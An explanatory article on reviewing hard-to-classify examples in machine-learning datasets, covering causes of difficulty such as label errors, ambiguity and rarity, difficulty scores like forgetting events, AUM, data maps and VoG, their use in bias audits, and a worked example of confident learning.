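# Reviewing hard-to-classify examples to correct datasets and audit models for bias

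## What a hard example is and why people review it

Reviewing hard examples is a form of quality control for machine learning. A program picks out the cases in a dataset that models handle worst, and people who know the subject work out why. The recorded answer may be wrong, the case may have no single right answer, or the model may be bad at cases of that kind. Dataset maintainers use these reviews to correct their data, and auditors use them to look for groups of people whom a model serves badly.

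Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier learns from a training set of examples. Each example has a label, which is the answer that a person or an automatic process recorded. Developers then run the classifier on a test set of examples that were not used in training and count how often its predictions match the labels. Both steps treat the labels as correct, so a wrong label in the training set pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and a wrong label in the test set makes a correct prediction count as a mistake.

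Enough wrong labels can lead a developer to choose the worse model. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, simulated this on small photographs, with 40% of the labels wrong both in training and in the set used to compare models. One classifier scored higher than another on the wrongly labelled comparison set, 46.5% to 45.9%, but lower against clean labels, 65.8% to 69.9%.

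A hard example is one that models often get wrong, learn late in training or answer inconsistently. This definition deliberately leaves out the cause, which the reviewer has to find. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compared methods for measuring "hardness" and found that researchers meant different things by the word, even when their methods were closely related.

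Review happens in rounds. A program uses one or more models to compute a difficulty score for every example, which ranks the examples from easy to hard. Either a cut-off on the score or a screen then selects a batch of examples for people to read, called the flagged examples. A screen is a rule that keeps some examples and drops the rest, such as keeping those that every model fails. Experts judge the flagged examples under written criteria. The maintainers act on the verdicts, for example by correcting a label or collecting more data, and usually retrain the model. Then they measure again and, if the budget allows, start another round.

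In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read single lines of handwriting. They then scored each line by the number of character edits between the model's output and the recorded transcription, relative to length. People checked the highest-scoring lines and found wrong transcriptions, badly cut lines, pages scanned upside down, and a few stamps and signatures that were not lines of text. In the dataset where this worked best, 90% of the top 50 lines had a real fault. After cleaning and retraining, the model's character error rate fell by up to 1.8 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the test lines, which the team had also cleaned. People need to check the lines because difficult handwriting with a correct transcription also gets a high score, and an automatic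 rule would remove it.

### Four causes of difficulty

The simplest reason an example is hard to classify is a label error, a recorded label that is wrong under the task's own criteria. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has been the standard test of image recognition for more than a decade. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. One image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost identical to non-specialists. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Reviewers fix a label error by correcting the label, but finding the right one can take considerable work, as it did with the snake.

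An example is ambiguous if competent people can defend more than one label for it, or none. *Know What Not To Know* (2023) describes a test in which 30 crowd workers sorted phrases that people had written about a laptop or a jacket they wanted. For the phrase "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", 63% of them chose "don't know / unsure". The label is correct, because the dataset recorded which product the writer had in mind, but nobody can infer it from the text. Relabelling such an example doesn't help, but maintainers can accept several labels, mark it as undecidable, or tighten the criteria so that the same question gets the same answer every time. Volkov and colleagues tightened their criteria when annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun, adding a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations. Maintainers should remove an input with no defensible label, such as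 a photograph of a dog in a set of handwritten digits.

Images collected because they are hard to classify are often ambiguous. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), raters judged whether the proposed label fit the image in more than 10,000 image-label pairs from a public challenge. For 38.5% of the pairs, neither "yes" nor "no" reached a two-thirds majority.

Rare examples have the right label but belong to a kind that seldom occurs in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives the example of a lobster half hidden by background clutter, when most lobster pictures show the animal clearly. Maintainers should keep rare examples and, if they can, gather more like them. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) adds the option of giving them more weight in training. A simple score may not distinguish rare examples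 from mislabeled ones. When D'souza and colleagues mixed the two in one training set, both ended up with the same low probabilities under ordinary training, so deleting the lowest-scoring examples would have removed both.

The remaining cause is a real weakness of the model. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The classifiers were close to 95% accurate overall, but they missed 19.09% of the blond women and 62.65% of the blond men. Correcting labels will not close a gap like that. The developer has to change the model or its training data, perhaps by adding photographs of blond men, or warn users where the model fails.

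Blond men are also rare in that dataset (0.85% of the training images, against 14% for blond women), which probably explains much of the failure. Rarity and weakness therefore overlap, but a reviewer claims more by reporting a weakness than by calling a single example rare. A weakness applies to a whole slice, meaning a subset of the data that shares a describable feature, so no single photograph can establish it.

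In practice these causes occur together, and wrong labels can be more common than real difficulty. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and kept the 1,892 that every classifier got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the new annotation, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed one kind of object. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) shows photographs on which a model did worst. In one of them a tie is plainly visible, but the dataset's labels omit it, so the photograph was counted as having no tie.

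### What a limited review can find

Experts review only a subset because reviewing everything would take too long and would mostly confirm labels that are already right. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), expert reviewers spent about 67 seconds on each image. At that pace, reviewing ImageNet's validation images once would take some 930 hours, and those images mostly show everyday things. Medical data need specialists, who are scarcer. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a public collection of 112,000 chest X-rays that were labeled by an error-prone program from the written reports; in one large effort, radiologists reviewed 4,500 of them. Knowing where errors are likely can therefore save reviewers a lot of time. For *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product descriptions with machine-made labels, a panel of language models voted on each label.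 The panel's verdict was always right when it was unanimous, and right 65.1% of the time when agreement fell below half. Experts settled 1,416 disputed cases out of 12,726.

Choosing which examples to review can help experts find more errors in the same amount of time, though many errors may remain. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples has 500 wrong labels, and experts have time to review 500 examples. If they choose examples at random, about 5% will be mislabelled, so they will find about 25 errors. If they instead review 500 examples flagged by a screen, and 40% of those are mislabelled, they will find 200 errors, eight times as many, but leave the other 300 in the dataset.

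Two measures describe this result. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really have the fault sought, here 200 out of 500, or 40%. Recall is the share of all the examples with the fault that the screen flagged, here 200 out of the 500 wrong labels, which is also 40%. The figures coincide only because the experts read exactly as many examples as there are errors. In general,

recall = precision × (number flagged ÷ number of errors).

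If the experts read 1,000 examples and precision falls to 30%, as expected further down a ranking, they find 300 errors. Recall rises to 60%, but 700 of the examples they read need no correction.

Reviewers learn a screen's precision by reviewing the examples it flags. To estimate its recall, they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged examples, because recall depends on errors in examples that nobody has opened. In the calculation above, a sample of 200 from the remaining 9,500 would contain about six errors.

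How many errors a screen catches depends partly on how strict it is. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used groups of classifiers to filter out suspect examples automatically. When they removed an example only if every classifier rejected its label, they lost little good data but kept more of the bad. A majority vote removed more of both. They preferred the unanimous rule where data are scarce. False alarms matter less when an expert reviews the flagged examples, because each takes only a minute or so to check and the good examples are kept.

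The eightfold gain above is an assumption. In simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, Bernhardt and colleagues measured gains of up to fourfold over random selection. They ranked clear mistakes ahead of ambiguous images, which used more of the budget because they needed more opinions to reach a majority.

The errors that a screen misses are not random. Many scores come from a model trained on the same labels being checked. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, found frequent, systematic errors because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on such labels learns the mistaken convention and confidently predicts the wrong labels, so this kind of screen works best on occasional mistakes.

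### Correcting data and auditing for bias

People review hard examples to correct datasets and to audit models for bias, and these two aims need different evidence. To correct a dataset, a reviewer checks whether the label is right, one example at a time. Each answer is useful on its own, since fixing even a single mislabeled X-ray improves the dataset.

People who audit a model for bias look for patterns across groups. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. When an interviewee wanted a definition of unfairness, the researchers defined it as any case where a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may consider undesirable. Under that definition, an auditor can learn very little from one misclassified blond man. The finding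 is the difference between the two rates, 62.65% and 19.09%, which can't be calculated from failures alone because they also depend on how many blond men the classifier got right. In an audit, flagged examples are therefore leads to follow up on the full data.

Hard examples can still be valuable leads. Holstein and colleagues found that product teams often struggled to anticipate which groups to check and often lacked information about individuals' group membership. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same kind of person among the failures may notice a group that nobody had thought to check.

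Reviewing hard examples serves both aims when a dataset has label bias, meaning that label errors depend on the group a person or case belongs to. Each correction fixes one record, and counting corrections by group shows how the errors are distributed. The two aims can also conflict. A maintainer who deletes hard photographs to clean up a dataset may delete most of the blond men, and with them the evidence that the model fails on blond men.

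### Where the method came from

The basic loop comes from active learning, which predates modern neural networks and has a model choose the examples that people label next. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) addresses the problem of rare classes. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest and people can label 500 texts, a random sample will usually contain no member of the class. Lewis and Gale had a classifier pick the texts it was least certain about, asked for labels on those, retrained the classifier and repeated. On newswire headlines, this cut the number of labels needed for a given quality by as much as 500-fold. A review differs from active learning in that the chosen examples already have labels, and the expert decides whether those labels should stand.

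A separate line of work grew out of inspecting outliers. In the 1990s, researchers with large databases of handwritten characters looked for the few most informative entries, and the same methods helped them remove corrupted records.

The proposals of 2019 and 2020 combined these ideas for auditors. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied what a network loses when engineers shrink it to save memory. They suggested that people could inspect the images on which the full and shrunken networks disagree, and cited precedents from 1992 and 2017. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) proposed a score for ranking a whole dataset by difficulty, so that auditors with limited time could review the hardest examples. The ranking also revealed something about how a model behaves, since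 early in training the apple pictures with the lowest scores were disproportionately of red apples. The blond-hair study, also from 2020, argued for using hard examples in bias audits. Labels for attributes such as gender and age are expensive to collect and raise privacy concerns, so Hooker and colleagues proposed giving domain experts a batch of hard examples small enough to review, chosen without those labels.

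## Scores that rank examples by difficulty

In their 2019 study of compressed networks, Hooker and colleagues found hard images by looking for disagreement between two populations of models. Engineers compress a network by pruning it, which removes the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that are closest to zero. The researchers trained 30 full networks on ImageNet and 30 pruned ones at each of several pruning levels, all from random starting weights. For every test image they took the most common prediction in each group. If the two differed, they called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE:

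image x is a PIE if mode(predictions of 30 full networks) ≠ mode(predictions of 30 pruned networks)

The rule does not use the recorded label, so it also works on unlabelled images. It gives only a yes or no for each image, so it can filter images but not rank them. With 90% of the weights removed, 10.27% of ImageNet's test images were PIEs.

A full network classified 39.81% of those PIEs correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because when two groups most often predict different labels for an image, at least one of those labels is wrong. PIEs contain only about a quarter of the full network's errors, because it also misclassified almost 19% of the remaining images, and there are nearly nine times as many of those.

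To learn what kind of images PIEs were, Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 images, half of them PIEs, to 85 volunteers who did not know which were which. The volunteers answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the label described an object in the picture and whether three candidate labels were close in meaning.

| Attribute | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label incorrect or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
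| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs fine-grained distinctions, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.72% | 14.37% |

The first row gives a precision of 20% for finding label errors, about double that of a random sample of ImageNet. If the PIEs in the study were typical of those at 90% pruning, reviewing all 5,136 would find about a fifth of all images with bad labels.

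Hooker and colleagues also wrote that PIEs are harder for humans to classify, but their study did not test this. The volunteers coded attributes of images and judged labels that the researchers supplied. They were not asked to name the object, so the study did not measure whether people classify PIEs less accurately than other images. People would probably find it harder to tell two kinds of crab apart than to tell a crab from a canoe, but that is an inference from the coding.

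PIEs are also noisy. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy practically unchanged (76.65% against 76.68%) but still produced 2,019 PIEs, probably because the networks' votes on many images are almost evenly split, so a trivial change can change the majority. Comparing two separately trained groups of full networks would show how many PIEs arise by chance.

PIEs are hard to recommend today for choosing examples to review, because finding them takes sixty training runs and gives only a yes-or-no answer. The comparison is still useful to engineers who compress models. In *Compress and Compare*, Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built an interactive tool for inspecting individual examples on which compressed models behave differently, and tried it with eight compression specialists.

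### Scores from a single training run

Other scores need only one training run, because they use the predictions a network makes during training. A fully trained network may have memorised its training labels, including the wrong ones. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels in a set of small photographs, their network still ended training with no errors on that set.

Suppose a classifier learns to mark three invented film reviews as positive or negative. One is plainly positive, one is so mixed that either label is defensible, and the last is glowing but mislabeled as negative. The table shows the probability that the classifier assigns to each review's recorded label after each epoch (one pass through the training set).

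| Review | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mislabelled | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

**Forgetting events.** The simplest score counts forgetting events, which Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) defined in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* as changes from a correct to an incorrect prediction. With two labels, a prediction is correct when the probability of the given label exceeds 0.5. The ambiguous review has two forgetting events because the classifier is right after epochs 2 and 4 and wrong after epochs 3 and 5. The easy review has none, and neither does the mislabelled review, because the classifier never got it right. Toneva and colleagues therefore ranked never-learned examples as if the network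 had forgotten them infinitely often.

The counting adds almost no computation to training. Each time the network trains on an example, a program compares the current prediction with the previous one and adds one to a counter if the prediction has gone from right to wrong. The program misses changes that happen between these comparisons, so the count is a lower bound.

Toneva and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. The network forgot the images with changed labels most often, and it learned none of them without forgetting them later. But when the researchers left the labels alone and added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the counts were similar. A high count therefore does not distinguish a wrong label from a noisy image. The score also cannot rank the easiest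 images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images had no forgetting event in any of five runs, so they all have the same score. This matters little to reviewers, who start with the most forgotten images.

**Area under the margin.** A count of right and wrong answers discards how close each prediction was. The margin keeps that information. It is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest raw score for any other label, and the area under the margin (AUM) is the average over T epochs:

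AUM = (1/T) × Σₜ [ zₜ(recorded label) − highest zₜ(any other label) ]

Here z stands for the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. With two labels the margin equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so the three reviews have AUMs of 2.67, 0.02 and −2.33.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) introduced the area under the margin (AUM) as a score for finding label errors. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, explain that the score reflects a tension between memorising the recorded label and training updates that push the network towards the label it would otherwise predict. In the 2020 paper's method for choosing a cut-off, the developer adds fake examples that behave like mislabelled ones during training, and treats every real example with a similar or lower AUM as mislabelled. Rare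 examples may also fall below the cut-off, so it is better for choosing which examples experts review than for deciding which to delete. Computing AUM takes one training run but requires the logits at every epoch, whereas confident learning, another method for finding label errors, needs only predicted probabilities.

**Data maps.** Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, described each example by two numbers instead of one. Confidence is the mean probability of the recorded label over E epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

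confidence μ = (1/E) × Σₑ pₑ

variability σ = √[ (1/E) × Σₑ (pₑ − μ)² ]

For the ambiguous review, the five probabilities add up to 2.50, so μ is 0.50. The differences from the mean are −0.15, 0.20, −0.25, 0.30 and −0.10. Their squares add up to 0.225, and the square root of 0.225 / 5 is 0.21. The same arithmetic for the other two reviews gives these results:

| Review | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
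|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.10 | easy to learn |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.21 | ambiguous |
| Mislabelled | 0.10 | 0.05 | hard to learn |

A data map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Most examples fall at the top left, where the model is consistently right. Hard-to-learn examples fall at the bottom left, where the model's predictions consistently disagree with the recorded label. Examples on the right are called "ambiguous" because the model's predictions for them vary between epochs, though competent people may find them clear. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with the votes of several annotators and found that low confidence often went with human disagreement. Once they knew an example's confidence, its variability added little information about that disagreement.

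Confidence is therefore the score to use for finding errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences that each have a blank and two possible answers. They retrained the model and fitted a simple rule to separate flipped from unflipped labels by confidence alone, then applied the rule to the original data. One hard-to-learn sentence contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting and asks who was careless, and the recorded answer is wrongly Amy.

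Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged sentences without seeing the recorded answers. They judged 67% of the flagged sentences mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. On SNLI, a set of 500,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, the figures were 76% and 4%.

That is good precision, but recall looks poor. The rule flagged some 15,000 SNLI pairs, of which 76% is 11,400. If 4% of the other 485,000 are faulty too, the rule missed 19,400, and its recall was about 37%. This is a rough estimate, since the 4% comes from about two pairs in a sample of 50. On WinoGrande the rule flagged only 31 sentences, while 13% of the rest would be about 5,000. (The researchers report checking 50 flagged sentences from each dataset, which is hard to square with 31.)

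The map requires one training run and a record of the predictions after each epoch. It has no natural boundaries between regions, so the number of flagged examples depends on where someone draws them. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, split three Russian text datasets at the median variability, which places half of any dataset in the ambiguous region. To flag examples, they sorted them by confidence and cut where the curve bends most sharply. This flagged between 9% and 14% of each dataset. Confident learning flagged under 4% of the largest dataset and 35% of the smallest, where it flagged 829 of the 2,337 examples and the map flagged 256. Without an expert check of the flagged texts, nobody can tell which count is more accurate.

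### Scores from gradients and early errors

A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. For the variance of gradients (VoG), Agarwal and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel of an image affects the network's raw score for the image's class. They repeated this at several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and measured how much the answer moved. Up to a constant factor, the score is

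VoG = average over pixels i of Σₜ (gₜ,ᵢ − ḡᵢ)²

where gₜ,ᵢ is the gradient for pixel i at checkpoint t and ḡᵢ is its mean over the checkpoints. They then subtracted the mean score of the image's class and divided by the class's standard deviation, so that each image competes only with others of its class. High scores went to cluttered pictures, extreme close-ups and partly hidden objects.

The score requires one training run plus a gradient calculation for every example at every checkpoint, and Agarwal and colleagues found that three checkpoints were enough. An auditor can compute it with the predicted class instead of the recorded one, so it also works on unlabelled data. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) adapts the score to text by replacing the pixels with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words.

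The choice of checkpoints can reverse the ranking. In the first three epochs, the images with the highest VoG had the lowest error rates, because easy examples dominated the early changes. In the last three, the images with the highest VoG had the highest error rates. An auditor who saved only the early checkpoints would therefore give reviewers the easiest images. The evidence on label errors is also limited. Agarwal and colleagues showed that shuffled and unshuffled labels had different mean scores (p < 0.001), but with tens of thousands of images, even a small difference reaches that level of significance, and a difference in means does not show how many of the top-ranked images are mislabelled.

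*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) proposed two scores that are available after a few epochs. Their purpose was to find examples that a developer could drop from training to save computing time. The error norm, EL2N, is the length of the vector of prediction errors:

EL2N = ‖ p(x) − y ‖₂

Here p(x) lists the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest. The gradient norm, GraNd, is the expected length of the gradient of the training error with respect to the network's weights. It estimates how much one example would change those weights in a single training step. On CIFAR-10, the images with the highest scores were blurrier, or showed objects from strange angles or against unexpected backgrounds.

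With two labels, EL2N reduces to √2 × (1 − p), so it measures at one epoch the same probability that a data map averages over several. This can mislead. The ambiguous film review scores 0.42 after epoch 2 and 1.06 after epoch 3, while the mislabelled review scores 1.27 and 1.34, so the ambiguous review looks fairly easy at one epoch and nearly as bad as the mislabelled one at the next. GraNd has a more serious problem, because a replication, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), confirmed the original results overall but not those for GraNd at initialisation, before the network has learned anything.

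EL2N has another weakness when one class is much smaller than the other. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,676 sexist posts and 18,865 others. When they removed more than a quarter of the data, starting with the highest EL2N scores, they removed most of the sexist posts. Reviewers who read the removed posts would have seen most of the smaller class, whether or not its labels were wrong.

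They found the opposite with a third score, pointwise V-information (PVI), which compares a model that reads the text with one trained on blank inputs:

PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | blank)

A low value means that the text did little to help the model predict the label, so the example counts as hard. Removing the easiest 20% by PVI eliminated almost all the sexist posts, probably because of the class sizes. About a fifth of the posts were sexist, so a model without the text should give that label a probability near 0.2, and a sexist post can then score up to 2.3 bits. The label for other posts starts near 0.8, so they can't score above about 0.3 bits. A sexist post whose correct label gets a probability of only 0.6 from the classifier therefore ranks as easy by PVI, but as hard by EL2N because many other posts get 0.95. Ranking within each class, as VoG does, avoids the problem.

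### How far the scores agree

Outside such lopsided data, the scores mostly produce similar rankings. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and computed eight scores, including forgetting events, AUM, VoG, GraNd and EL2N. They added two scores from earlier work and left out PIEs. They averaged the scores over the runs and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Every pair of scores correlated at more than 0.6, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation. Some similarity is expected, since several of the scores summarise the same predicted probabilities in different ways. A score that takes little compute can therefore often replace one that takes much more. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025)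 cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and a memorisation score from earlier work.

The position of any one example is much less certain. When Kwok and colleagues ranked the images twice, each time averaging over five new runs, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. Toneva and colleagues had reported an average correlation of 89.2% between forgetting counts from different random starts. Both results can be true because the broad contrast between easy and hard images keeps the correlation high even when individual images trade places. Hard examples varied more from run to run than easy ones, so the ranking is less reliable for the examples that reviewers check.

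Using more training runs makes the rankings more stable, except with some gradient-based scores. When Kwok and colleagues combined all the scores into the one shared dimension, the ranking was about as unstable as those from the individual scores. With only one run, it therefore means little whether an example falls just above or just below the cut-off.

Researchers disagree about how stable VoG is. Agarwal and colleagues called its variation across ten random starts negligible, with a mean standard deviation of 3.81 × 10⁻⁹. Whether that is small depends on the gaps between different images' scores. Seedat and colleagues compared whole rankings across runs and found that scores based on probabilities, margins or losses ranked examples most consistently, while rankings from gradient-based scores varied more.

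Difficulty also depends on the kind of network. Kwok and colleagues could tell which of two common designs had produced a set of scores from the scores of just eight images, chosen because their difficulty differed most between the designs. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) ranks examples by prediction depth, roughly how many layers a network needs to reach its final answer. Two networks designed for images agreed more closely with each other on that ranking than one of them did with a plain network not designed for images. Swayamdipta and colleagues warn that drawing the data map with another model may move an example to a different region.

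Difficulty scores transfer between models better for easy examples than for hard ones. Toneva and colleagues found that largely the same images were never forgotten by a small, simple network and a bigger one, so a small model is a reasonable tool for deciding which examples reviewers can skip. To find a particular model's failures, an auditor needs scores from that model or a closely related one.

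Agreement between scores does not show that they find real faults. To test that, Seedat and colleagues planted eight kinds of hard example in clean data and measured how well 13 scores recovered them. The planted examples included random wrong labels, plausible wrong labels, unrelated images and pictures shifted partly out of frame. Data maps, a close variant of them and AUM did best overall. GraNd did comparably well when hard examples were few, but did worse than these as their share grew. Differences between scores in the same family were not statistically significant, so the choice between two confidence-based scores hardly matters.

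Seedat and colleagues also found that the scores detected random label errors far more easily than plausible ones, such as a car labelled as a truck. Human annotators tend to make the plausible kind. All the scores performed worse as the share of hard examples rose, and Seedat and colleagues advise using them only when that share is low. None of the scores shows which kind of fault an example has.

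### Which scores work for large language models

Most of these scores require training a classifier for several epochs on a labelled dataset and recording what happens during training. Developers of large language models usually train on most of their text only about once, and outsiders who pay to use a model can't observe its training. Which scores can be used therefore depends on how the model is trained and who has access to the training.

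| Score | Access needed | Cost | Works on a model behind a paid service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIEs | Control over training and pruning | 60 training runs | No |
| Forgetting events | Predictions during training | One run | No |
| AUM | Logits at each epoch | One run | No |
| Data map | Probabilities at each epoch | One run, plus a prediction for every example after each epoch | No |
| VoG | Saved checkpoints and gradients | One run, plus at least three gradient calculations per example | No |
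| EL2N | Probabilities early in training | A few epochs, preferably in several runs | No |
| Item response theory | Right and wrong answers from many models | Every model answers the questions | Yes |

People still use scores from training when they fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Shevchenko and Bruches drew their data maps in 2026 with a modest-sized language model. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) applies data maps to datasets written by language models. The map of sentiment data from Google's Gemma 27B had easy, hard and ambiguous regions similar to those of human-made data. Gemma's emotion data contained no hard-to-learn examples, so anyone who tests a classifier only on such data may overrate it.

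The order in which models learn examples also seems to be a real property of some language-model data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measured how many training steps a model needed to learn each of 300 test pairs of preference data, where each pair has two answers and one is marked as better. The order was consistent over ten runs with different training samples and with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, though larger models may behave differently.

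When only the answers are available, difficulty has to come from comparing many models on the same questions. According to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), item response theory (IRT) remains a common foundation for this. Educational testers developed IRT for exams. In its simplest form, each model m has an ability aₘ, each question i has a difficulty dᵢ, and

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aₘ − dᵢ))

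A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. If every model has answered every question, this simplest version ranks the questions exactly as their error rates do. The estimates are useful when different models have answered different questions, because a strong model's failure then raises a question's estimated difficulty more than a weak model's failure does.

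IRT assumes the answer key is correct, so a question with a wrong reference answer looks very difficult. It also cannot rank the questions that every model fails, because the models' answers set no upper limit on how difficult these questions are. Reviewers often most want to read these questions.

Difficulty for models often differs from difficulty for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares IRT difficulty with human measures and finds little or no positive correlation on most datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the correlation was mostly absent or negative. The match is closer in mathematics. In *RIDE* (2025), human difficulty ratings of competition-style problems had a rank correlation of −0.52 with models' average accuracy, and of 0.34 with IRT difficulty estimated from 35 models' responses. Reviewers can therefore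 expect many flagged questions to look easy. These questions deserve a closer look because the answer key may be wrong or the models may share a weakness.

Language models' estimates of difficulty do not reliably match how hard people find an example. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), language models predicted how hard exam questions would be for people, without access to students' answers. Their estimates converged on a shared ranking that differed from the human one, and larger models were not reliably better.

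## Flagging labels that a trained model disputes

A reviewer who ranks examples by difficulty still has to guess how many labels are wrong and how far down the list to read. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method that estimates the number of wrong labels and flags labels that are likely to be wrong. The method needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities, so it works with any kind of classifier. Northcutt and colleagues also released it as a free package called cleanlab.

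### How confident learning counts errors

The probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning that each comes from a model that was not trained on that example. Otherwise the model may have memorised the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers for 40 epochs on photographs that people had labelled, often wrongly. By the end, the classifiers predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels, so flagging every photograph whose label differed from the classifier's prediction would have caught at most 1% of the errors.

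Northcutt and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. They split the dataset into four parts, train a model on three of them, collect its predictions for the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction. If the suspect labels are in a test set, a model trained on the separate training set is enough.

Each class then gets its own threshold, which is the mean probability of the class among the examples that carry its label:

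tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) × Σ p(class j), summed over the nⱼ examples labelled j

Separate thresholds help because a model may assign much higher probabilities to one class than to another. An example counts as a likely member of class j if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If it meets the thresholds for several classes, it counts towards the most probable of those classes, and if it meets none, it is not counted.

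Suppose an archive has ten scanned pages, five labelled "letter" and five labelled "memo", and a model gives these out-of-sample probabilities:

| Page | Given label | P(letter) | P(memo) | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| B | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | letter |
| C | letter | 0.85 | 0.15 | letter |
| D | letter | 0.40 | 0.60 | none |
| E | letter | 0.10 | 0.90 | memo |
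| F | memo | 0.10 | 0.90 | memo |
| G | memo | 0.15 | 0.85 | memo |
| H | memo | 0.20 | 0.80 | memo |
| I | memo | 0.25 | 0.75 | memo |
| J | memo | 0.80 | 0.20 | letter |

The threshold for letters is the mean of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10, which is 0.64. The threshold for memos is the mean of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20, which is 0.70. Page D reaches neither. Counting the other nine gives a table of given against likely labels:

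| | Likely letter | Likely memo |
|---|---|---|
| Given letter | 3 | 1 |
| Given memo | 1 | 4 |

The letter row adds up to four, but five pages carry that label, so the method multiplies the row by 5/4, giving 3.75 and 1.25. The memo row already adds up to five. The estimated number of wrong labels is therefore 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, or 22.5% of the archive.

Northcutt and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which examples to flag. Their default flags the examples in the off-diagonal cells, here pages E and J. A simpler rule flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label, which would add page D. The other three use the estimated counts to set how many examples to flag. One of them flags the estimated number of errors in each class, starting with the examples whose label has the lowest probability.

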